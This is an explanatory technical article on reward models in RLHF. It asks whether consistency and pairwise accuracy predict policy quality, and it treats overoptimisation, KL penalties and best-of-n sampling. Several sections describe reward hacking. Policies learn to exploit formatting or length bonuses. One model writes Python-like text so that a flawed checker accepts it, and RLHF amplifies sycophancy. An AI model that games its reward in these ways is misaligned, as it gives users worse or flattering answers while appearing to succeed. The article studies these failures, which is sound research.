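# Whether reward model consistency predicts downstream policy quality and reward hacking

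## What does it mean for a reward model to be consistent?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how good the answer is. Companies that train chatbots use these scores in place of human judgment because having people grade every answer written during training would cost far too much. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Companies use the scores either to pick the policy's best answers or to train it to write better ones. Many reward models give an answer a different score when someone rewords, reformats or pads it without making it better or worse. Researchers call this inconsistency, but not all tests of consistency measure the same thing.

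In the 2010s, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems to raise automatic metrics that counted the words an output shared with a reference text, and some of those systems learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Modern reward models grew out of a different line of work. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces it from human feedback on games and robots in 2017, through summarisation in 2020, to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022. Gehrmann also counted citations and found that papers on metrics and papers on reward models rarely cite each other. The two groups of papers often use different names for the same method.

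### Training on preference pairs

The training data consists of pairs. For one prompt, a person or another AI model reads two answers and marks the better one, which need not be right in any absolute sense. Developers then take a language model, attach a small output layer that turns its final internal state into a score $r$, and adjust the network until preferred answers tend to score higher. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the scores to the preferences:

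$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the annotator preferred A, and the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula then gives the annotator's choice a probability of 73%. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, here 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31, and the next update would raise A's score relative to B's more strongly. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 73%. A raw score of 12 therefore means nothing on its own, and researchers usually rescale scores before comparing two reward models.

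The standard test of a finished reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing gets 50% on this test. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% and leaves a wider range of scores above chance.

Accuracy ignores margins, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5. Malik and colleagues therefore added a small set of questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model earns full credit on these questions only if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. A reward model that scores "green" far above "red" can therefore lose credit even when ordinary accuracy would record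 no error.

### From scores to a policy

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm in early work, does this through many small updates. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

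Most implementations also charge the policy for drifting away from its starting point. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the penalised reward for an answer $a$ to a question $q$ as

$$R(q,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid q)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer five times as likely as it was, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the answer loses 0.16 points. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and so the whole term goes by the name of KL penalty.

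The policy that maximises this penalised reward gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from this known form. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the original, while a small $\beta$ turns modest differences in score into large differences in probability.

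Best-of-n sampling also has a KL divergence, although it involves no training. The divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for four answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

### The meanings of consistency

The most common test is to rewrite the prompt and both answers in a labelled pair without changing their meaning, then check whether the reward model still prefers the same answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from such rewritten pairs, compares rankings rather than scores because few edits are perfectly neutral. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer preserves its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a slightly lower score might be fair. If both answers are in quotation marks, they share the same flaw and their ranking should not change.

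A stricter test needs only one answer and checks whether the reward model gives it the same score after it is paraphrased. The two tests can disagree. Wu and colleagues found edits that barely changed accuracy but drastically shifted the raw scores, and they suspect such shifts could make reinforcement learning unstable.

Consistency can also mean nearly the opposite, that a change of meaning should change the judgment. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way for Contrast Instructions, a test with pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. One prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models, the other for those in additive models, and "cyan, magenta and yellow" should score higher under the subtractive prompt. A reward model that gave every text the same score would be perfectly stable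 but would fail this test completely. Part of the test is close to plain accuracy, since the training loss already rewards picking the right answer over a wrong one for a fixed prompt. Only the part that fixes the answer and swaps the prompt differs. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a study of models that score mathematical reasoning step by step, applies both criteria, so that a score should barely change when an edit keeps the meaning and should drop sharply when the edit breaks the logic.

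The literature does not keep tests that preserve meaning separate from tests that change it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines instability as a flipped ranking after a meaning-preserving change, then equates it with the "reward inconsistency" of Shen and colleagues, who had changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary, which seems right. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also uses a strict definition, counting a reward model as unstable on a pair if any meaning-preserving change flips the ranking. Its experiments search for such a change by repeatedly rewording the words to which the score is most sensitive. *reWordBench* applies a fixed list of edits and averages the drop in performance, which is a milder test because a reward model could do well on average and badly in the worst case.

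Accuracy and stability do not always go together in practice. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. Some were accurate on average but changed their verdicts with the wording, while others were consistent but inaccurate. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout, switched between failure and success on more than half of all recordings when the instruction was rephrased to describe the goal instead of the action, or the reverse.

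### Changing one answer or both

What a test can detect depends heavily on whether an edit is applied to both answers or only one. In an invented example, someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. One answer correctly recommends boiling diluted vinegar and rinsing, and the other recommends wiping the outside with a damp cloth. A reward model scores each answer twice, once as plain prose and once as a bulleted list with the same content.

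| | Plain prose | Bulleted list |
|---|---|---|
| Vinegar (right) | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Damp cloth (wrong) | 1.0 | 2.2 |

A ranking test that reformats both answers can detect when a reward model treats a feature unevenly, but it misses an even bonus of any size. Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that removes limescale and 1.0 to one that doesn't, and adds 1.2 points to either answer when it is formatted as a list. If both answers are reformatted, the right one still wins by one point and the reward model passes, because the bonus cancels in the subtraction, just as a constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. A 12-point bonus would cancel too. The ranking would flip only if the list added over one point more to the wrong answer than to the right one. Reformatting only the wrong answer exposes the bonus, because that answer then wins 2.2 to 2.0.

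The bonus matters when competing answers differ in format. If a policy writes the vinegar answer as prose and the damp-cloth answer as a list, best-of-two sampling selects the damp-cloth answer.

Measuring the bonus means changing one feature of an answer and holding the rest fixed. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without lists misleads when the two groups also differ in other ways. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out that if the angry reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos but ignores tone can appear to dislike anger. They instead ask a language model to rewrite each text, changing only the target attribute. The rewriter still makes other changes. GPT-4o, for instance, almost always corrects typos. So they have the rewritten text rewritten again to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewritten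 versions, both of which have clean spelling.

Some features need no rewriter, because a simple program can delete them. Wang and colleagues define the counterfactual price of a feature as the average drop in score when they delete it from an answer and keep every other character:

$$p_k = \mathbb{E}\left[z(x,y) - z(x,y^{-k})\right]$$

Here $z$ is the rescaled score and $y^{-k}$ is the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ without feature $k$. The measurements used 18,537 answers from policies already trained with the reward model in question, with about 16 headers and bold passages and 15 list markers per answer. Deleting headers and bold lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by only 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, 2.4 times the sum. Removing one kind of formatting lowered the score much less when the other kind remained, so the separate effects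 understate the effect of formatting as a whole. This interaction also raises a difficulty for *RATE*, whose proof assumes that the rewriter's side effects and the target attribute add up without interacting.

It isn't necessarily a flaw for a reward model to give a response extra reward for a feature such as numbered steps, which help a reader who is following instructions while working. The problem arises when the extra reward exceeds what the feature is worth to a careful reader, and measuring that excess requires a second, better judge.

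Some tests mix the two designs. One experiment in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* appends a warning to the better answer, saying it may be harmful, and a reassurance to the worse one, saying it is safe. Because the additions differ, a flip in the reward model's preference reflects how it scores the two stock phrases more than any trouble with paraphrase.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

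Researchers had often noticed that a policy's reward model score kept rising after its answers had stopped improving, but tracking this with human labels was too expensive. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) introduced an experimental setup that used a second, larger reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against one of the proxies, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and used the gold model only to check the result.

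The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose for a while and then fell, and that stage, where the proxy improves and the gold score stalls or declines, is overoptimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each proxy ($\beta$ here has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in it. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. The KL penalty, in their set-up, worked like stopping early: it bought no extra gold reward at a given distance from the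 start, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues later reproduced the pattern with openly available models, and also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, to imitate the disagreement among human annotators.

Gao and colleagues also hypothesised that two proxy reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of how they reached that loss, and found what they called weak evidence for this. If the hypothesis held in general, developers could learn nearly all they need to know from a score on held-out pairs, and tests of consistency would add little.

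Overoptimisation describes the shape of a curve. One cause is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit, and a policy optimised against it soon writes answers far longer than any in that data. Random noise in the proxy does less harm. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for lucky errors, so the gold reward falls short of the proxy reward, but in Gao and colleagues' simple model of such noise, the gold reward never declines. An actual decline therefore suggests a systematic error in the proxy.

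The gold model is also imperfect, since it is a reward model trained on human preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between its labels and what people want. If the proxy and gold model both over-reward long answers, that shared error would never show up as a fall in the gold score.

Anyone choosing a reward model would want to know whether consistency, in any of its senses, predicts the quality of the resulting policy better than pairwise accuracy does, and whether policies learn to exploit the features that a reward model over-weights. The answers could well differ. A reward model with the kettle scores would pass every test that reformats both answers, but training against it would still push a policy towards lists.

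## Why would an inconsistency matter more once a policy is optimised against it?

Pairwise accuracy is an average over a collected set of pairs, and every error counts equally. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favour high-scoring answers, so an error that moves an answer to the top usually matters far more than one that reorders answers at the bottom. Two reward models can therefore have the same accuracy and produce very different policies.

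### Two reward models with equal accuracy

In an invented example, the true quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in ten has a feature unrelated to quality, such as a closing summary. Reward model A scores each answer at its true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.243. Reward model B makes no random errors but adds 2 points to every answer with the feature.

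*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives the accuracy of a reward model like A as an integral, which simplifies to $1 - \arctan(\sigma)/\pi$ when quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For A this gives 92.4%. B can only misrank a pair if exactly one of the answers has the feature, as in 18% of random pairs. B misranks such a pair when the answer with the feature is worse by less than 2 points, which happens in 42.1% of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives an error rate of 7.6%, so B's accuracy is also 92.4%.

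Best-of-n sampling separates them:

| Answers to choose from (n) | True quality of A's pick | True quality of B's pick | Share of B's picks with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 29% |
| 16 | 1.72 | 1.23 | 61% |
| 64 | 2.28 | 1.56 | 87% |

A perfect scorer choosing from 64 answers would get an average quality of 2.34, so A loses very little. B does about as well as a perfect scorer choosing from ten or eleven answers. About six of the 64 answers have the feature, and B usually picks the best of those. Its picks with the feature average 1.38, and its few picks without it average 2.78.

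Accuracy doesn't reflect the difference because it is measured over the whole range of scores, while best-of-n sampling keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the quality of the chosen answer as an average over score percentiles $u$, weighted by $n u^{n-1}$. With n = 64, half the weight falls on the top 1.1% of scores. In B's top 1.1%, 95% of answers have the feature, compared with 10% overall.

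B's picks still improve as n grows, but slowly. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling can get worse with a larger n only if expected quality falls as the score rises somewhere in the score's range. In the example, expected quality changes with the score at a rate of $1 - b^2 p(1-p)$, where $b$ is the bonus and $p$ is the chance that an answer with that score has the feature. With a bonus of 2, the rate reaches zero at one point, where $p$ is a half. Any larger bonus makes the rate negative there, so it becomes possible for quality to decline as n grows.

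Optimising against a real reward model can reduce accuracy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an openly available OpenAssistant reward model to choose among answers sampled from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 sampled answers per problem. On the harder BigBench-Hard tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute the declines to unusual answers that score well through spurious correlations, but the declines alone do not establish the cause.

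Such declines may not be common. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt from each policy, and found few failures, all of them in code generation. They also tested four reward models on GSM8K with up to 256 answers and found no statistically supported decline. However, their policies and reward models differed from those Yu and colleagues used. A decline that begins at 100 answers also would not appear in a pool of 32.

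The example also shows that some inconsistencies are more dangerous than others. Suppose A's random error changes whenever an answer is reworded. Rewording both answers would then flip A's ranking on 11% of pairs but never flip B's, as long as the rewording didn't change the feature. A would look less consistent than B on a paraphrase test, even though it gives much better picks. B's flaw, like the list bonus in the kettle example, shows up only in tests that edit just one answer of the pair.

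### How training changes the frequency of a feature

Written out in full, the best policy under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{init}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

The denominator is the average of the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ over the original policy's answers to prompt $x$. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt.

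To see what the tilt does to a feature, let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not. The new frequency of the feature is the weighted average of $f$. Subtracting the old frequency gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{init}}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{init}}[f e^{r/\beta}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{init}}[f]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{init}}[e^{r/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{init}}[e^{r/\beta}]} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{init}}(f, e^{r/\beta})}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{init}}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

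Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this exact form and use it to study why chatbots agree with users' false beliefs. When $r/\beta$ is small, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The constant 1 has no covariance with anything, and the denominator is close to 1, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{init}}[f] \approx \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{init}}(f, r)}{\beta}$$

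For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average score between answers with it and answers without it, where $p$ is now the feature's original frequency. For reward model B, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18. With $\beta$ at 10, the rule predicts a rise from 10% to 11.8% of answers, and the exact figure is 11.9%. With $\beta$ at 1, it predicts 28% but the exact figure is 45%, so the approximation gets the direction right but understates the increase.

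The comparison must be between answers to the same prompt. Recipes may contain more lists than jokes do and also score higher, but training cannot change which one a prompt asks for. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the covariance within each prompt and then average over prompts.

They also show that the rule applies even before a policy reaches the optimum. Early in training, each small update moves a feature in proportion to the same covariance, but the multiplier depends on the learning rate and the number of steps instead of $\beta$. If developers change the reward model partway through, the covariance between the feature and the *change* in score gives the extra movement.

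Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule. Shapira and colleagues show that the frequency of a feature changes by exactly $n\,\text{Cov}(f, U^{n-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As $n$ grows, $U^{n-1}$ shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the feature's frequency after selection approaches its frequency among those answers.

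The formula also shows how B's bonus affects reinforcement learning. Because the bonus is unrelated to quality, the weight splits into one factor for quality and one for the feature. At a given $\beta$, the optimal policy under B would have the same true quality as under a perfect scorer, but it would also have moved further from its starting point by adding closing summaries. B's policy has lower true quality than A's when both may move only the same fixed distance. At a KL divergence of 3.17, the same as for best-of-64, the optimum for A has an average true quality of 2.45, while the optimum for B reaches 1.86, with the feature in 82% of answers. If the feature also made answers worse, true quality would be lower still.

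### Why the price of a feature isn't enough

The counterfactual measure compares the reward for an answer with the reward for a copy that lacks one feature. Training raises the probability of whole answers, with everything they contain, without making that comparison.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for headings and nothing for length. Half of a policy's answers are long. Headings appear in 60% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones, and the answers are otherwise equal. Adding or deleting padding doesn't change the score, but long answers still score 0.4 points higher on average because they have headings more often. The covariance between length and score is therefore 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. With $\beta$ at 1, optimisation raises the share of long answers from 50% to 60%, even though length itself adds nothing to the score.

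A feature can also become rarer at first even though the reward model favours it. If a closing summary adds half a point to an answer's reward, but the policy mostly writes summaries in answers that otherwise score a full point lower, the covariance between summaries and reward is negative, so training initially makes summaries less common.

The score changes from adding individual features also may not sum to the change from adding them together, as Wang and colleagues found with headings and list markers. Covariance accounts for this because it uses the scores of complete answers. In their training runs, it predicted the policy's shifts better than the individual score changes did.

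The bonus a reward model gives a feature also doesn't measure how often a policy produces that feature. The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero when no answer has the feature, however large the bonus would be, and when every answer has it. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost nothing to amplify if a policy is confident enough never to endorse a user's false belief. Exposure accounts for this by multiplying how often a policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

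A rare feature can still become common under strong optimisation. If one answer in a thousand has a feature that earns a 2-point bonus, the feature's covariance with the reward is tiny, and with $\beta$ at 0.2 the first-order rule predicts a rise to only 1.1%. In the exact optimum, however, 96% of answers have it, because the tilt multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training may not get that far, because the policy must write such answers often enough for the updates to reinforce them. Shapira and colleagues show that strong optimisation can even reverse the direction that the first-order rule predicts, if a few answers with a normally low-scoring feature receive extremely high scores.

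### Random and systematic errors

A reward model usually makes the same error every time it scores a particular text, so calling its errors random means that they have no pattern a policy could learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random and systematic errors for automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong. Random errors are independent of the question and the answer, given whether the answer is correct, while systematic errors depend on the content, such as whether the answer contains a particular word or is close to the right number.

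Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, explain that algorithms like GRPO subtract the group's average reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$. With both error rates at 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the difference between them is 0.6 instead of 1. Over many updates, the policy still learns to give right answers, only more slowly. A systematic bonus doesn't shrink in this way, because every update pushes the policy towards the same feature.

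Egashira and colleagues tested this by training OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums with several decimal numbers. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. They then added known kinds of error to the checker. Randomly flipping 20% or 50% of the verdicts on right or wrong answers mostly delayed learning. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write Python-like code and put an arbitrary number in the answer box. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", training levelled off at 64.3%.

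A checker that makes fewer errors at the start can still lead to worse training. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted answers within a margin on either side of the right number, and training plateaued. They then removed the margin on one side, so the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the remaining errors pushed the model's answers consistently too high or too low.

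Systematic errors that *lower* scores did much less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The experiments used small models on an artificial task with right-or-wrong rewards, so they show what different kinds of error can do but don't measure how often real reward models make them.

Random errors can also do harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another study, with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, though part of this loss may have come from the training settings. A KL penalty makes some loss unavoidable. If noise reduces the reward difference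 to 60% of its original size while $\beta$ stays the same, the best policy is the same as under a clean reward with $\beta$ two-thirds higher, and longer training does not remove this effect.

The size of the largest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where extreme values are extremely rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are more common. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies can get enormous rewards with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality, by very rarely giving an extremely overrated answer. The theorem does not show that training would find these policies.

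Gui and colleagues reach similar conclusions for best-of-n sampling when true quality has an upper limit. As n grows, the selected answers approach the best possible quality if the errors are normally distributed, but level off below it if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails. With heavy-tailed errors, the selected answers eventually fall back to the quality of a random answer. Even normal errors can make them worse than a random answer if the errors are largest on bad answers, because the highest scores then go to bad answers with large positive errors. In one simulation where quality peaked and then fell, the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

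Heavy tails may be more of a theoretical worry than a practical one for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two openly available reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. However, their reassuring result assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they say is probably not true.

### When consistency does no good and errors do no harm

A reward model that gives every answer the same score is perfectly consistent but useless. The tilt weights every answer equally, so the policy doesn't change, and best-of-n sampling picks at random. Consistency therefore helps only if the reward model also separates good answers from bad ones. Even with an accurate reward model, the policy improves slowly if its answers all get nearly the same score.

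Some errors have almost no effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy with a single prompt and shows that an answer scoring below the policy's starting average generally doesn't gain probability. In the example, B's bonus raises an answer of quality −3 to a score of −1, above a better answer at −2. This ranking counts as an error in B's accuracy, but both scores are below B's average of 0.2, so training would make both answers rarer.

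An error in the reward model can even help the policy learn. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre answers that it already writes often. A reward model that scores those answers too low can speed up learning by steering the policy away from them, even though the error would lower the reward model's pairwise accuracy.

They also prove that wrong scores barely matter on answers the policy is very unlikely to write. In an extreme example, Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The strings they found were so improbable that a policy producing the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama 2-chat, more than twice that of best-of-1,000. That policy's gain in reward would be negligible.

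This protection is temporary. In the proof by Shang and colleagues, an error counts as negligible only if its starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The policy's answers also change as it learns, and a reward model may judge the new ones less reliably. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A test that uses answers from before training can therefore miss reward model errors that come up later in training.

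## How well does pairwise accuracy predict the resulting policy?

Pairwise accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well. It predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well, and there it mostly separates bad reward models from adequate ones. A consistency test therefore helps developers choose a reward model only if it predicts something that accuracy does not.

### Best-of-n sampling

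Malik and colleagues ran the largest test. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and a reward model's score is its average across the domains. Most prompts come with four answers instead of two, so the score isn't quite pairwise accuracy. To compare the score with results from best-of-n sampling, they used prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge and instruction following. They drew 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, and kept the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. Average results on the tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score.

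Scores on the benchmark's factuality questions had the highest correlation with overall results. Scores on the mathematics questions predicted mathematics and coding results especially well. Predictions were worse for instruction following and for one test of factual knowledge, but results on those two tests also correlated only weakly with results on the others.

The study's design probably makes the benchmark look slightly more predictive than it is. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, but so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model made little difference, and they settled on a weaker policy. The 113 reward models also covered a wide range of scores, and correlations are usually higher over a wide range than among a few strong candidates. A developer choosing between two leading reward models for a strong policy should expect less help from the benchmark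 than the correlation of 0.87 suggests.

Wen and colleagues had earlier found a looser relationship in a synthetic experiment. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, after randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each one. Each reward model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy here means agreement with the gold model on pairs from the original RewardBench. For each proxy, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

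$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised in the same way against the gold model. A value of 0.8 means optimising against the proxy achieved 80% of the improvement achieved by optimising against the gold model.

Accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 under best-of-1,280 sampling and at 0.64 under PPO with no KL penalty. A linear fit on accuracy accounts for 57% of the variation in the ratio for best-of-n and 41% for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak, which seems harsh for 0.75, but their plots also show reward models with nearly equal accuracy producing quite different policies.

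Similar accuracy didn't guarantee similar overoptimisation either. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n sampling moved further from the starting policy. With another, trained on data with 15% of the labels reversed, the gold reward fell noticeably for almost every proxy.

Wen and colleagues also ran best-of-n tests on reward models that differed in ways other than reversed labels. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. Among openly available reward models, tested with best-of-32 sampling, higher accuracy on RewardBench generally went with better answers, but again with a lot of scatter.

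Accuracy can also predict very little when people want different things from an answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks that test whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. The best benchmark's rankings of reward models had a correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

### Reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu policy, and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1. A version of Tulu trained on similar preference data with direct preference optimization (DPO) scored 60.3. DPO updates the policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

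| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three built on Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

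Benchmark scores distinguished the reward models with deliberately reversed labels, the worst of which lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. They did not help in choosing among the nine reward models in the first row. The one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8.

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst policies. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Although both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the mismatch left the policy barely better than it started. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Reward models built on Tulu also did worse when their training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts.

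The same mismatch did no damage in best-of-n sampling. The three Llama-based reward models picked better answers from the Tulu policy than any of the other 14 reward models did. In the published scores, excluding reward models with reversed labels, benchmark scores correlate at about 0.65 with best-of-16 results and about −0.72 with PPO results. The PPO correlation is negative because the top scorers in this group were also the mismatched ones, so it isn't evidence that accuracy does harm.

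The plateau may be partly due to how Malik and colleagues reported the results. For each reward model, they gave the best checkpoint from several training runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would look the same as one that improved and stayed good. The experiment can't show whether a more accurate reward model allows more optimisation before the policy gets worse.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compares two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before naming the better answer. The two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three accuracy benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. A single pair of runs doesn't show how common this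 is, but it shows that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of very different quality.

Developers have run into the same problem when choosing their own reward models. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same preference data. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 to 95.2. They used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, then tested the policies on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests on which another language model compares the answers.

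The policy trained with the largest reward model scored best on ArenaHard after a statistical adjustment for style. Training with the smallest one made the policy's answers longer, and that policy scored much higher on ArenaHard without the adjustment than with it. Answer length stayed much steadier with the 72-billion-parameter model.

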